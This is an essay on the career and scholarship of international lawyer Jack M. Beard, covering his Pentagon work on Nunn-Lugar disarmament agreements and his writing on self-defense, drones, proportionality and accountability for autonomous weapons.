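# Jack M. Beard: from Defense Department lawyer to Nebraska law professor

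## Who is Jack Beard, and what did he do at the Defense Department?

Jack M. Beard is an American international lawyer and professor emeritus at the University of Nebraska College of Law. His best-known work is about how international law applies to new military technologies, including drones, cyber operations, military satellites and autonomous weapons (which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action). He came to scholarship late, after working as a lawyer at the US Defense Department from 1990 to 2004, where much of his job was helping other countries get rid of weapons.

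### Training and early service

Beard paid for college with a Reserve Officers' Training Corps scholarship, which covers tuition in return for later service as an officer. He studied international affairs and Russian at Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service and spent a semester of his junior year at Leningrad State University in the Soviet Union. *A Lawyer's Trek to Law's Last Frontier* (Hechler, 2023), which draws on interviews with Beard, recounts that he first planned a career in military intelligence but changed his mind because of his courses in international law.

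He graduated in 1980. The Army let him postpone his service to earn a law degree at the University of Michigan, which he finished in 1983. He then served four years on active duty as a government lawyer, part of that time in the Judge Advocate General's Corps, the Army's legal branch. After that he worked in the office of an Assistant Secretary of the Army, and in 1989 he received a master's degree in law (LL.M.) from Georgetown, in international and comparative law. He also served in the Army Reserve. Nebraska Law's official biography lists chief of the International Law Section in the Office of The Judge Advocate General among his Army posts. He retired from the Corps as a lieutenant colonel.

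### The Pentagon job

In 1990 he moved to the Office of the General Counsel, the civilian legal office that serves the Secretary of Defense. His title was Associate Deputy General Counsel (International Affairs). Schaefer (2025) shortens this to Associate General Counsel in *Professor Jack Beard*, the law school's notice of Beard's retirement from teaching, but the official biography and Beard's own 2002 byline use the longer title. The two titles indicate different ranks. The General Counsel is the department's chief lawyer, deputies under the General Counsel run the main fields of law, and an associate deputy works one level below the deputies, close to the drafting.

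In international affairs, Beard mostly drafted agreements with other governments. According to his Nebraska Law biography, he handled arms control agreements, defense cooperation and basing agreements in the Middle East, and programs to dismantle weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet Union. He was also the senior lawyer on many American negotiating delegations. A basing agreement sets the terms on which one country's forces may use another's airfields, ports and storage sites, including whose courts will try a soldier accused of a crime. The biography doesn't name any of the Middle East agreements, but his work on the former Soviet Union is much better documented.

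### Nunn-Lugar

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, it left about 27,000 nuclear weapons to four new states. Russia had most of them, but Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus became, on paper, the world's third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear powers, according to *With Courage and Persistence*, the Defense Department's history of the aftermath (Harahan, 2014). In practice, Moscow kept control of all the weapons. Congress had already passed a law that year, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, under which the United States would help secure and destroy the Soviet arsenal and pay for the work. The program is formally called Cooperative Threat Reduction, but most people call it Nunn-Lugar.

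Washington and Moscow both wanted the weapons out of Ukraine. The United States did not want the break-up to create additional nuclear powers, and Russia wanted to be the only one left, as the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* explains. American contractors were going to cut up silos and bombers on the territory of a recent enemy, alongside local firms, with money that Congress would want accounted for. The program needed lawyers because the two sides still had to settle questions in writing before work began, such as who would pay the victims if a rocket motor exploded and whether American officials could come and check what had become of the equipment.

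The agreements had two layers. An umbrella agreement between the United States and the other country's government set the general terms for all the work in that country. Implementing agreements under it, usually between the Defense Department and a particular ministry, each covered one kind of job. Kazakhstan, for example, signed its umbrella agreement with the United States on December 13, 1993. In October 1995, the Defense Department and Kazakhstan's energy and industry ministry signed an implementing agreement on eliminating the infrastructure for weapons of mass destruction, which they amended four times by the middle of 2000. This structure let officials add or change projects without reopening the terms that had been hardest to get.

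The hardest of these was probably liability. The Russian umbrella agreement shielded the American government and its contractors from virtually all liability for accidents during the work, according to Guarino (2014), in *U.S. Nuclear Security Efforts in Russia Stalled Amid Ongoing Ukraine Crisis*. Moscow accepted this when it was desperate for help, but two decades later it no longer was, and it let the agreement expire in June 2013, partly because it no longer wanted to give that protection. Other terms dealt with inspection. In an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), a former Defense Department negotiator recalls bargaining with Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan for the right to check on donated equipment at short notice. The Americans wanted to confirm, for example, that a computer was being used for the purpose for which they had supplied it.

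In their foreword to Harahan's history, Nunn and Lugar credit the program with deactivating more than 7,600 strategic nuclear warheads and destroying more than 2,500 nuclear-capable missiles, 1,187 missile launchers, 155 bombers and 33 submarines. The Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet on WMD Threat Reduction Efforts* puts the missiles at 2,531 and also lists more than 600 shipments of nuclear warheads to safer storage or destruction. Ukraine had held around 1,800 warheads. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons in December 1994 and had sent all of the warheads to Russia by 1996, in return for reactor fuel and security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Harahan said in a talk at the Wilson Center that dismantling the missiles, bombers and bases took about ten years and cost the United States $630 million.

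Beard told Hechler that he became "the principal lawyer in the Defense Department" for negotiating the umbrella and implementing agreements with all four countries. No other record describes his role as strongly. The National Security Archive (2021), a research institute at George Washington University, has published the program of an event marking Nunn-Lugar's twenty-fifth anniversary, with short biographies of the people it calls the principals. Beard's biography describes his work there more modestly, as responsibility for "a variety of issues," including arms control agreements and help with dismantling weapons. According to the program, Ambassador James Goodby was chief negotiator of the agreements, Gloria Duffy, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, helped negotiate them, and Michael Demeo, a Navy commander, was on the umbrella agreement team. The program also lists another lawyer,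 Royal Gardner, who drafted and negotiated agreements with the same four countries from 1993 to 1995. Harahan's index lists Beard on a single page, in a chapter on Ukraine, and Goodby on eleven.

None of this contradicts Beard's claim to have been the department's principal lawyer, which is a different job from chief negotiator. Harahan wrote mostly about the officers and managers who ran the projects, so a lawyer could do a great deal and hardly appear. It seems fair to say that Beard was one of the main lawyers on the agreements, that "principal" is his own word, and that the totals are for a whole program that employed hundreds of officials and continued for years after he left. His 2013 Secretary of Defense Medal for Exceptional Public Service doesn't settle how large his role was, since the University of Nebraska–Lincoln ties it to his later work as a consultant to the department.

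### Anthrax

The Soviet biological weapons program was harder to deal with than the nuclear weapons, which could be counted, because much of it consisted of laboratories, strains of bacteria and people who knew how to use them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*, the program had about fifty research and production centers, and thousands of its scientists were unemployed or underemployed after funding stopped.

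Beard (2002) discussed the efforts to contain this in *A New Urgency About Anthrax*, a conference paper for the American Society of International Law. One of the sites was Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, a complex of 25 buildings that, by the figures he cites, could produce up to 300 metric tons of weapons-grade anthrax in ten months. Another was Vozrozhdeniye Island, which Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan share. In 1988 Soviet scientists secretly shipped hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria there in steel canisters, dumped them into pits and destroyed only some of them.

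Beard knew the legal tools from the nuclear work. Uzbekistan signed an umbrella agreement in June 2001, and an implementing agreement on former biological weapons facilities followed on October 22, while letters containing anthrax were killing people in the United States. That timing explains the "new urgency" in his title. The usual approach to arms control, treaties among many countries, was also in trouble. In late 2001 the American government infuriated European delegates by refusing to support a draft protocol to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. Agreements with individual countries could at least get specific hazards, such as a pit of anthrax, cleaned up.

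### The case for self-defense

Beard's other 2002 publication, *America's New War on Terror*, was longer and more contentious. When the United States began bombing Afghanistan on October 7, 2001, it told the UN Security Council that it was acting in self-defense. Beard (2002) defended that claim. He was still a Defense Department lawyer and added the usual note that the views were his own. He argued as an advocate, choosing the grounds on which the American position was easiest to defend.

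The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, but Article 51 makes an exception for self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." Some lawyers think an older and broader right of self-defense survived the Charter. Beard describes that view with some sympathy but does not rely on it. He argues that September 11 was an armed attack even under a strict reading of Article 51.

He argues this mainly by comparing September 11 with the attack that led the United States to bomb Libya in 1986. A bomb in a West Berlin discotheque had killed an American serviceman and a Turkish woman, and the UN General Assembly condemned the US raid by 79 votes to 28. Critics said that the discotheque bombing had not happened on American territory, that it was too small and isolated to count as an armed attack, and that Washington had not shown its evidence. Beard finds that none of these objections applies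 to September 11. Al-Qaeda struck inside the United States, killed thousands of people, and had been attacking American targets for years. Washington also showed its intelligence to its NATO allies this time, and they accepted it.

He then turns to state practice, meaning what governments do and say, which is evidence of what international law requires. In September 2001 the Security Council twice explicitly reaffirmed the right of self-defense in response to a particular terrorist attack, which it had never done before. Beard, who had spent a decade on basing agreements, also gives weight to countries' permission to fly over their territory. A state that lets another use its territory for an unlawful attack may itself be guilty of aggression, so granting that permission is a fairly risky way of expressing agreement. A week into the bombing, 44 countries had opened their airspace to American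 forces. In 1986 France had refused to let American bombers cross its territory on the way to Libya.

The argument is weaker for the Taliban, the government that sheltered al-Qaeda, than for al-Qaeda itself. The United States had financed and equipped the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. In 1986 the International Court of Justice nevertheless declined to attribute the contras' actions to the United States, because it found no clear evidence that Washington controlled them closely enough. By that test, sheltering al-Qaeda seems insufficient to attribute its attack to Afghanistan.

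Beard cites the ruling in a footnote and argues that the law had since changed. In 1992 the Security Council declared that a state can violate the Charter's ban on force merely by acquiescing in terrorist activity on its territory. By the end of 2000 it had demanded that the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden and close the training camps. These resolutions make a convincing case that the Taliban had broken its obligations, but they don't quite establish that the September 11 attacks were the Taliban's own armed attack. Beard seems aware of this gap, since he limits his conclusion to attacks this devastating where the link between the terrorists and their host is this well established. He also notes that nothing in the Charter requires an aggressor to be a state. That alternative argument would justify striking al-Qaeda, but it does less to justify a war against the government in Kabul.

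### Two kinds of liability, and the law of war

The trouble over the Taliban is a problem of state responsibility, which is the liability of a state, rather than a person, for breaches of international law. A state may owe compensation or face sanctions, while individuals are tried in criminal courts, where prosecutors have to prove what each defendant did. After the discotheque bombing, the United States held Libya responsible and bombed it within days. Fifteen years later, a German court convicted four people, one of them a Libyan diplomat. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military superiors can also be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they culpably failed to prevent or punish them.

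Beard's article is about when a state may resort to force. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict or the law of war, is a separate body of law that governs how a state fights once it has done so. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the fighting. Most of the questions Beard later asked about drones and autonomous weapons fall under this law.

Two of its rules come up constantly. The rule of distinction requires a force to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. For example, the rule of distinction allows a commander to bomb an ammunition depot next to an apartment building, because the depot is a military objective. But proportionality requires the commander to judge beforehand,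 on the information available, how many residents the blast is likely to kill and how much losing the depot would matter to the enemy. The law has no formula for weighing one against the other. In the 2002 article, Beard uses "proportionality" in a different sense, from the law of self-defense, where it limits the scale of a state's whole response to an attack.

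## How did weapons technology enter his scholarship?

Beard came to full-time teaching unusually late. While he worked at the Pentagon, he taught part-time at Georgetown, George Washington, Johns Hopkins and American University, and in 2002 he was a full-time visiting professor of political science at the US Naval Academy. UCLA's law school hired him as a full-time professorial lecturer in 2005, 22 years after he finished law school. He told Hechler that people usually start an academic career within a couple of years of graduating. He was a good teacher, judging by the awards Nebraska Law lists from Georgetown (2000–2001), Johns Hopkins (2003) and UCLA, where the class of 2008 elected him Professor of the Year.

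Beard found the writing harder. He told Hechler he "wasn't familiar with" it, though he had published two articles in 2002. By his own account, he found his subjects in two errors he had seen repeatedly at the Defense Department. People there believed that each new weapon was invincible and would make its competitors obsolete, and they assumed that nobody else would ever have it. They thought this way about computers in the late 1990s, then about drones, and also about satellites, which seemed safe because they were 22,000 miles away. Beard concluded that every new weapons technology creates vulnerabilities along with capabilities.

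He gave this account in a 2023 interview mostly about his work on space, and his publications only partly support it, since they show a less direct route. Neither of the 2002 articles, on self-defense and on anthrax, is about new American weapons. His next three publications, all from 2007, dealt with the Military Commissions Act, nuclear nonproliferation and the Biological Weapons Convention. He first wrote about drones in 2009. So he seems to have come to new weapons through treaties about old ones, as one might expect of an arms control lawyer.

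### A ban nobody could check

The longest of these works linking his two careers is *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes*, published in the April 2007 issue of the American Journal of International Law. Beard (2007) begins by noting that, despite the Biological Weapons Convention's ban, people have produced biological weapons deadlier than anyone imagined in 1972.

He blames "indeterminacy." An indeterminate rule is binding law, but its wording is too vague to settle whether a state has broken it. The convention forbids biological agents in types and quantities that have no justification for peaceful or protective purposes, but it doesn't specify what quantity is excessive or which equipment a peaceful laboratory shouldn't have. Vaccine and weapons programs both need live germs, so judging compliance depends heavily on what the owner says the germs are for.

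The secret American biodefense projects that the *New York Times* reported on in 2001 were an awkward example. One, Project Bachus, tested how hard it would be to build a germ-weapons plant from parts anyone could buy, and whether such a plant would be detectable. A European official complained that the projects made "gray areas grayer still."

The convention also did not provide for inspections. Members can complain to the UN Security Council, but by 2007 none had. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* names the Soviet Union and South Africa as members that ran secret germ-warfare programs. Beard uses the Prisoners' Dilemma, a model from game theory, to explain why the lack of inspections matters. All states may be safer if all disarm, but a state that disarms alone is worse off than if it had kept its weapons. Each state therefore needs to know what the others are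 doing, and has a reason to hedge if it can't find out.

Inspections without clear rules don't help much either. In the early 1990s Britain, the United States and Russia visited one another's facilities without agreeing on what would count as a violation. American officials believed they had found clear evidence of continuing weapons work in Russia. Russian officials visited plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, and Russian state media then accused Pfizer of making biological weapons. The visits stopped after 1994. Beard would keep the convention's broad ban but add specific restrictions on what an offensive program needs. He warns against a list of permitted germs and quantities, because a state could use it to get around the ban.

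The US government rejected the draft protocol on inspections because, it said, the protocol would not improve verification and would put national security and business secrets at risk (Dando and Whitby, 2025). Ward (2004) thought the negotiations were heading for a text that would seriously harm the convention itself. This is a reasonable objection to that protocol, but it does not undermine Beard's diagnosis. A weak inspection system would have the same fault he finds in the convention, since it would reassure governments without giving them much information.

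### The Predator over Kabul

In *Law and War in the Virtual Era* (2009), Beard defended the principle of proportionality. He conceded that its key word, "excessive," is vague and has given armies a great deal of discretion. But he argued that governments and courts had applied the principle so often, in so many fields, that it had lost much of its vagueness. He also thought that drones would soon make it much harder to evade.

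Beard starts with the American bomber crews over Tokyo in the Second World War, who were told to spare the emperor's palace but were free to burn whole residential districts, with no lawyers close at hand. He contrasts this with the first night of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, when a CIA-operated Predator drone was watching the roads out of Kabul. Its crew, thousands of miles away in the United States, apparently had a chance to kill Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader. The decision rested with the commander of US Central Command, whose lawyers were advising on the strike while the target was still on the move. They reportedly raised the likelihood of excessive civilian casualties, and the strike did not go ahead. Beard relies on press accounts and an Air Force Association report for this story, and Donald Rumsfeld, then the defense secretary, later denied that the lawyers were responsible.

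Beard calls the machines that made this possible "virtual military technologies." He means reusable weapons systems, robots, vessels and vehicles that people control from a distance or that are partly autonomous. He excludes cruise missiles and guided bombs, which also strike from far away. The distinction matters because a drone can stay and watch as well as make an attack more accurate, as a guided bomb does.

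After September 11, the Pentagon set out to deny its enemies sanctuary through "persistent surveillance," the sustained observation of people and places in real time. Satellites can observe a given spot only intermittently, and pilots of spy planes get tired. The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, could stay in the air for up to thirty-six hours and survey 40,000 square miles.

### Losing the old excuses

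Beard's argument has two parts, persistent surveillance and "virtual distance," his term for how remote control moves the crew away from the battlefield while bringing it closer to headquarters. States had long excused civilian deaths by citing the danger and strain of combat, and he thought remote control would remove much of that excuse.

His main evidence comes from NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo. NATO flew much of the campaign above 15,000 feet to avoid Serbian air defenses. On April 14, its pilots mistook tractors and other civilian vehicles near Djakovica for a military convoy and killed at least seventy refugees. A committee at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that flying that high was not unlawful, but thought the crews could have benefited from viewing the target from a lower altitude. A drone can fly lower without putting a crew at risk.

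Two days earlier, a NATO crew had fired at a railway bridge in Serbia and hit a passenger train crossing it, then fired at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, explained that the man guiding the missile had only a five-inch screen. Beard argues that a drone overhead would have given the crew another view. It might have done little to prevent the first strike, since the train appeared moments before impact, but the crew had time to look again before firing the second missile.

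### From more information to stronger duties

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but accepts many of its main provisions as customary law. What is feasible depends on an army's resources. The tribunal's committee wrote that commanders must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system and have their forces use the "available technical means" to identify targets. So a commander who has a drone may have to use it to look for civilians.

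An army could still reply that drones are scarce, or that their video never reaches the officer planning the strike. Beard's answer, probably the cleverest part of the article, is that the US military in Iraq and Afghanistan was already sending drone video to small units because it needed the video to fight insurgents. It could hardly tell a court that sharing the same video to protect civilians was impractical.

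He applies this argument to the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which American aircraft bombed in 1991 after intelligence reports that the Iraqi secret police were using it as a headquarters. Families were also sheltering there, and about three hundred civilians died, more than a hundred of them children. US officials said that their limited surveillance had not shown civilians entering each night. Beard argues that officials could not use that excuse if a drone had watched the bunker for days beforehand.

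But another official said at the time that the military was collecting more intelligence than it had time to look at. More cameras could make this worse. Beard recognizes the problem but expects reorganized, networked armies to get the right pictures to the right people, though this was still largely a prediction in 2009.

Better information also lets commanders estimate civilian deaths before ordering a strike. Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners needed Rumsfeld's approval for any strike that might kill 30 or more civilians, and 40 or 50 targets met that threshold. The law treats such deaths as incidental, even though they are no longer accidental. Beard calls this "grim math," but he thinks proportionality judgments should begin there because it makes planners confront the expected deaths. Outsiders who obtain video of a strike can also judge afterward what the crew saw and when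 they should have stopped. At Djakovica, the strikes went on for more than two hours, until pilots with binoculars spotted civilian vehicles.

He takes the duty furthest in discussing the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The bombs worked properly, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates and the databases for checking them were out of date. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, told Congress that his department was responsible for fixing such systems. Beard infers that keeping targeting databases accurate is becoming a legal precaution in its own right. The precaution is sensible, but a promise to do better after a disaster is weak evidence that a government accepts a new legal obligation, and the United States paid China *ex gratia*, meaning without admitting that it owed the money.

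Beard calls these effects unintended because the military bought drones to find and strike more targets at less risk. He argues that in doing so it also gave lawyers a larger role, gave critics a better record, and weakened some of its own best excuses, an outcome he calls "a study in irony" in his conclusion. Poorer countries might even hold rich ones to a higher standard of care.

The article draws less directly on the two Pentagon errors than the interview suggests. It describes an American faith in military technology and notes that at least forty-one countries were operating drones by 2005, so nobody could expect the United States to have them to itself. But it discusses the spread of weapons to enemies mainly in a footnote on unintended consequences. Beard focuses instead on a legal consequence, which he rather welcomes.

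### Did it protect civilians?

Beard already had some contrary evidence. He notes that NATO greatly increased its air strikes in Afghanistan in 2008, reversing a decline in civilian casualties. He also acknowledges that drones expand the range of people and places an army can attack, and that some commentators feared they would make wars easier to start. He leaves both problems outside the article. This keeps the argument manageable, but doesn't address the possibility that the number of strikes could rise even as each one became more careful.

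Critics of drones tend to begin with what Beard left out. Kalpouzos (2018), in *The Armed Drone*, treats the drone as both a weapon and a symbol, and criticizes the promise of precise war that it carries. Andresen (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict*, offers more damaging evidence. Military officials routinely call their recent wars, including the one against ISIS in Iraq and Syria, the most precise in history, yet thousands of civilians continue to die. He blames the law itself, which he says was not designed for wars in which states rely heavily on air power and enemy fighters live among civilians.

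If Andresen is right, enforcing proportionality more strictly will help less than Beard hoped, because the rule permits many of the deaths. The deaths are consistent with Beard's narrower claim that drones raise the standard of care, but they show that a great many civilians can still die under a higher standard. Surveillance improves estimates of how many people a strike will kill, but it doesn't help a commander weigh those deaths against the target, a judgment Gillard (2018) still describes as extremely complex in both law and practice.

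Beard's argument is stronger on what an attacker must do before striking. Amichai Cohen and David Zlotogorski, whose book is presented in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Volume 6*, want to move the proportionality debate toward precautions before an attack and investigations of violations. More information should make the most difference in these two areas, but someone still has to use it. Beard's mechanism depends largely on military lawyers who can see the evidence and object in time, and governments can change both their number and how much they are allowed to say. Rumsfeld tried to cut their number soon after the Kabul episode and failed.

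Some lawyers see no need for new rules. *If It Ain't Broke Don't Fix It* defends the traditional proportionality analysis as flexible enough for drones and urban fighting. Beard disagrees with this less than the title suggests, since he doesn't propose a new rule either. He thinks the existing rule demands more of an army with better surveillance.

If feasible precautions grow with an army's technology, they presumably shrink when an enemy disables it. Blank (2025), in *The Law of Armed Conflict*, considers a war in which an equal or nearly equal power shuts down satellite navigation, imaging and communications. Commanders would still have to apply the law "in the dark." Beard wrote the 2009 article with wars against insurgents in mind, and his optimism there depends on the drone staying in the air and in contact with its crew. His later warning about invincible weapons applies to his own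 article.

He returned to the subject in 2018 with *The Principle of Proportionality in an Era of High Technology*, a chapter in *Complex Battlespaces*, the first volume of the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies*. Its title covers much more than the remotely controlled machines he wrote about in 2009, and by then he had also written about cyber operations and autonomous weapons. The chapter opens the part on "Complexity in Technology" and is followed by one on lethal autonomous weapons. His argument about drones is harder to apply to those weapons because it assumes that a person is watching the screen and can still call off the attack.

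## What did he argue about autonomous weapons and human responsibility?

In *Autonomous Weapons and Human Responsibilities*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Law, Beard (2014) argues that as machines take over more of an attack, it becomes very hard to assign responsibility for the result to a person or even to a state. He concludes that the law's central requirement for autonomous weapons is human judgment.

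### The continuum of autonomy

Before an attack, a person or a machine has to detect an object, identify it and decide to fire. Beard places weapons on a continuum of autonomy by how many of these steps the machine performs, and he divides the continuum into three groups.

Fire-and-forget munitions are the least autonomous. A pilot launches a missile, for example, which then steers itself to the target using its own radar. The pilot may have no way to call it back, but has already decided what to attack and where. In this respect the missile isn't so different from an artillery shell.

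The Phalanx is a defensive, radar-guided gun that the US Navy began mounting on its ships around 1980. It shoots down incoming missiles in the last seconds before they hit. Once the crew has put it in automatic mode, it can search for targets, track them and fire without another command. Armies use a land version against rockets and mortar shells. Few people object to these guns, probably because they guard a fixed place or a ship, fire mostly at other machines, and often have few civilians nearby.

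The last group consists of future mobile combatants, which would move around a battlefield looking for people and vehicles to attack. Some of the technology already worked when Beard was writing. In 2013 the X-47B, an experimental unmanned Navy aircraft, landed itself on an aircraft carrier. But landing on a ship is a much better defined problem than distinguishing a farmer digging a ditch from an insurgent burying a bomb.

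### Half a second

Beard doubts that an operator's veto over a defensive system means much when the operator has only half a second to use it. Operators often keep such a veto, which lets governments say that a human remains in charge. But half a second is too short to check a radar track against another source or ask a superior, so the operator can only trust the machine or override it blindly. If the machine is nearly always right, the operator has little reason to override it.

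More time doesn't necessarily solve this. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later noted that the batteries ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained their crews to trust the software.

People also make mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew believed it was descending to attack them. Beard therefore asks whether there was access to *effective* human judgment, which takes time and usable information, and not only whether a human was involved.

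### Legal and moral objections

Beard argues that autonomy alone doesn't make a weapon illegal. The main legal tests for a weapon itself are whether it causes needless suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim it at a military target or limit its effects. Autonomy doesn't determine the answer to either. A crew may be acting entirely lawfully when it sets a Phalanx gun to automatic in the open sea, but it would be reckless to do so beside a busy airport.

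He also separates legal objections from moral ones. Many people believe a machine should never kill a human being, however accurate it is. They may be right, but an accurate attack on a tank doesn't violate distinction or proportionality just because no person chose the tank.

Moral and legal objections to autonomous weapons overlap somewhat. Since 1899, treaties on the law of war have included the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the dictates of public conscience" in cases the treaties don't cover. Opponents of autonomous weapons use the clause to turn moral revulsion into a legal argument. Lawyers disagree about whether it can outlaw a weapon without a treaty, and it is hard to name a weapon it has outlawed that way. Beard himself asks who is responsible when an autonomous weapon does something the law forbids.

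### Who is to blame?

Suppose an army sends an autonomous aircraft to destroy armored vehicles. The aircraft finds tractors carrying refugees, as NATO's pilots did near Djakovica in 1999, classifies them as a military convoy and kills seventy people.

To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors have to prove the accused's state of mind as well as the deaths. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the accused must have intentionally directed an attack at civilians, or launched an attack knowing it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but not ordinary carelessness. Beard considers several candidates for blame and finds that none fits well.

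The maker or programmer produced the software that misidentified tractors as armored vehicles. If a programmer did this on purpose, the case is easy. Otherwise it is negligence at most, and it probably happened years earlier, in peacetime, in code that hundreds of people worked on. The victims could try to sue the manufacturer, but since 1988 the US Supreme Court has largely protected contractors who build equipment to government-approved specifications, and even a successful suit for damages would not convict anyone of a crime.

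The officer who deployed the aircraft seems easier to hold responsible, since launching it was a deliberate act. If the officer knew that it confused tractors with tanks and sent it over a road full of refugees anyway, a court could convict. But if the aircraft had passed its tests, the officer expected it to attack tanks. The more reliable the aircraft has been, the harder it is to show recklessness, so an officer is easier to convict for deploying a crude weapon than a sophisticated one.

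The officer's commander could be judged under command responsibility, which has a lower mental threshold because the superior need only have known of the crime or had reason to know. However, the doctrine requires a subordinate who committed a crime. A machine has no criminal intent, so its attack on the tractors isn't a crime that the commander could have punished. The commander would also have had difficulty preventing the attack if the aircraft chose its target and fired within seconds. After a first massacre, the commander would have reason to know about the fault, and sending the aircraft out again would look much worse, but that wouldn't establish responsibility for the first seventy deaths.

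Joint criminal enterprise does not fit the many people who contributed to the weapon. The Yugoslav tribunal developed the doctrine to convict members of a group for crimes they had planned together and, in its broadest form, for further crimes that they could foresee and whose risk they willingly took. Even the broadest form requires a common criminal plan. The common plan of the engineers, procurement officials and officers behind the aircraft was to destroy enemy armor, which is lawful in war.

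The machine itself has no intentions in the sense that criminal law requires, and nobody can meaningfully punish it. An army could scrap the aircraft, but that would not be a punishment, since it would do the same with any defective equipment. The International Criminal Court can also try only natural persons.

So criminal law can deal with malice and gross recklessness, but it is likely to fail when everyone involved behaved reasonably and the machine still killed people no soldier should have attacked.

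### Why the state doesn't fill the gap

Beard mainly argues that the difficulty of finding a guilty individual "foreshadows fundamental problems" in holding states responsible too, even though holding a state liable doesn't require convicting anyone.

This is less intuitive than the argument about individuals, but it makes sense because civilian deaths alone do not prove a violation. Distinction and proportionality both depend on what the attacker aimed at and expected. When the Yugoslav tribunal applied proportionality, it asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances would have expected. All of this assumes that somebody assessed the target.

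Nobody expected the aircraft to hit tractors. The officer expected tanks. The aircraft had sensor readings and perhaps a score, and it isn't clear that a score of 0.8 for "military vehicle" amounts to an expectation. The state can call the incident a malfunction, which sounds like an accident rather than a breach. A state may also avoid accepting responsibility when a human crew is involved. After the *Vincennes* disaster, the United States eventually paid the victims' families without admitting liability. But investigators could at least interview the crew and compare what they believed with what their instruments had shown.

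Beard therefore argues that distinction and proportionality require a meaningful connection to human judgment. How much connection a weapon needs seems to depend on where it falls on the continuum. A captain who turns on a Phalanx knows the stretch of sea, the likely threat and the few minutes or hours the gun will be on automatic, and so has already judged most of what matters, while an officer who sends a machine into a city for a week to look for fighters has judged very little.

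Beard thought that access to effective human judgment was already emerging as the deciding factor in practical restrictions on the most advanced weapons and in how lawyers framed their concerns about them. This position is narrower than a ban because it restricts what an army may leave to a machine but still allows the defensive guns that navies already rely on.

### The case for a ban

In 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. *Losing Humanity* argued that such weapons could not comply with the law of war, that they would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from shooting, and that nobody would be accountable for them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had made the argument about accountability in 2007. He held that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths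 in it. Since neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine could fairly take the blame, he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

Beard agrees with much of this reasoning about blame, but because he separates law from morality, he can accept the difficulty Sparrow raises without concluding that the weapons are already illegal. Human Rights Watch has since extended the argument to human rights law. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that gaps in accountability would deny victims their right to a remedy. The report focuses on the victims of an attack, while Beard is mostly concerned with whether anyone broke the law of war.

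Supporters of a ban can also use Beard's earlier work against him. "Meaningful connection to human judgment" is as indeterminate as the wording he criticized in the Biological Weapons Convention. A government could claim that a half-second veto or one signature on a deployment order satisfies it. But Beard's arms control work also gives reasons to distrust a ban. A ban would need better definitions, and even then a software update could turn a remotely piloted aircraft into an autonomous one, a change that an inspector looking at the airframe might not see.

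### The case that existing law is enough

In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher defended autonomous weapons against Human Rights Watch. They thought the group had confused weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons, and Beard agrees. Schmitt and Thurnher also thought a machine could handle much of a proportionality assessment. Armies already use software to estimate how many civilians a strike will kill, and people could set conservative limits in advance, such as the most civilian harm the machine may cause to destroy a tank.

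On this view, people exercise their judgment when they set the weapon's limits, and whoever sets those limits or launches the weapon remains responsible. This is a good answer for short missions against a few kinds of target. It becomes weaker as the mission gets longer, because a target's value can change. A tank blocking a bridge on the morning of an attack matters more than the same tank abandoned in a field the next day, and the person who set the limits may not have known about either situation. The disagreement with Beard is largely about how long before an attack someone can set the limits and still count as having judged it.

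Heller (2023) disputes the idea that machines need human understanding. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier, when real soldiers are tired, frightened, angry and biased. If a machine tells civilians from fighters more accurately than soldiers do, it seems perverse to reject the machine for not understanding what a civilian is. The crew of the *Vincennes* is a good example that supports his argument.

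Beard's article appeared nine years earlier, so it doesn't address Heller's argument. Part of Beard's case still holds because it is about responsibility rather than accuracy. Even a machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers will sometimes kill the wrong people, and someone will have to decide whether those deaths broke the law. But Heller does identify a drawback to Beard's position. If human judgment makes attacks less accurate, requiring it in every attack would kill more civilians in return for clearer responsibility, and civilians might not choose that.

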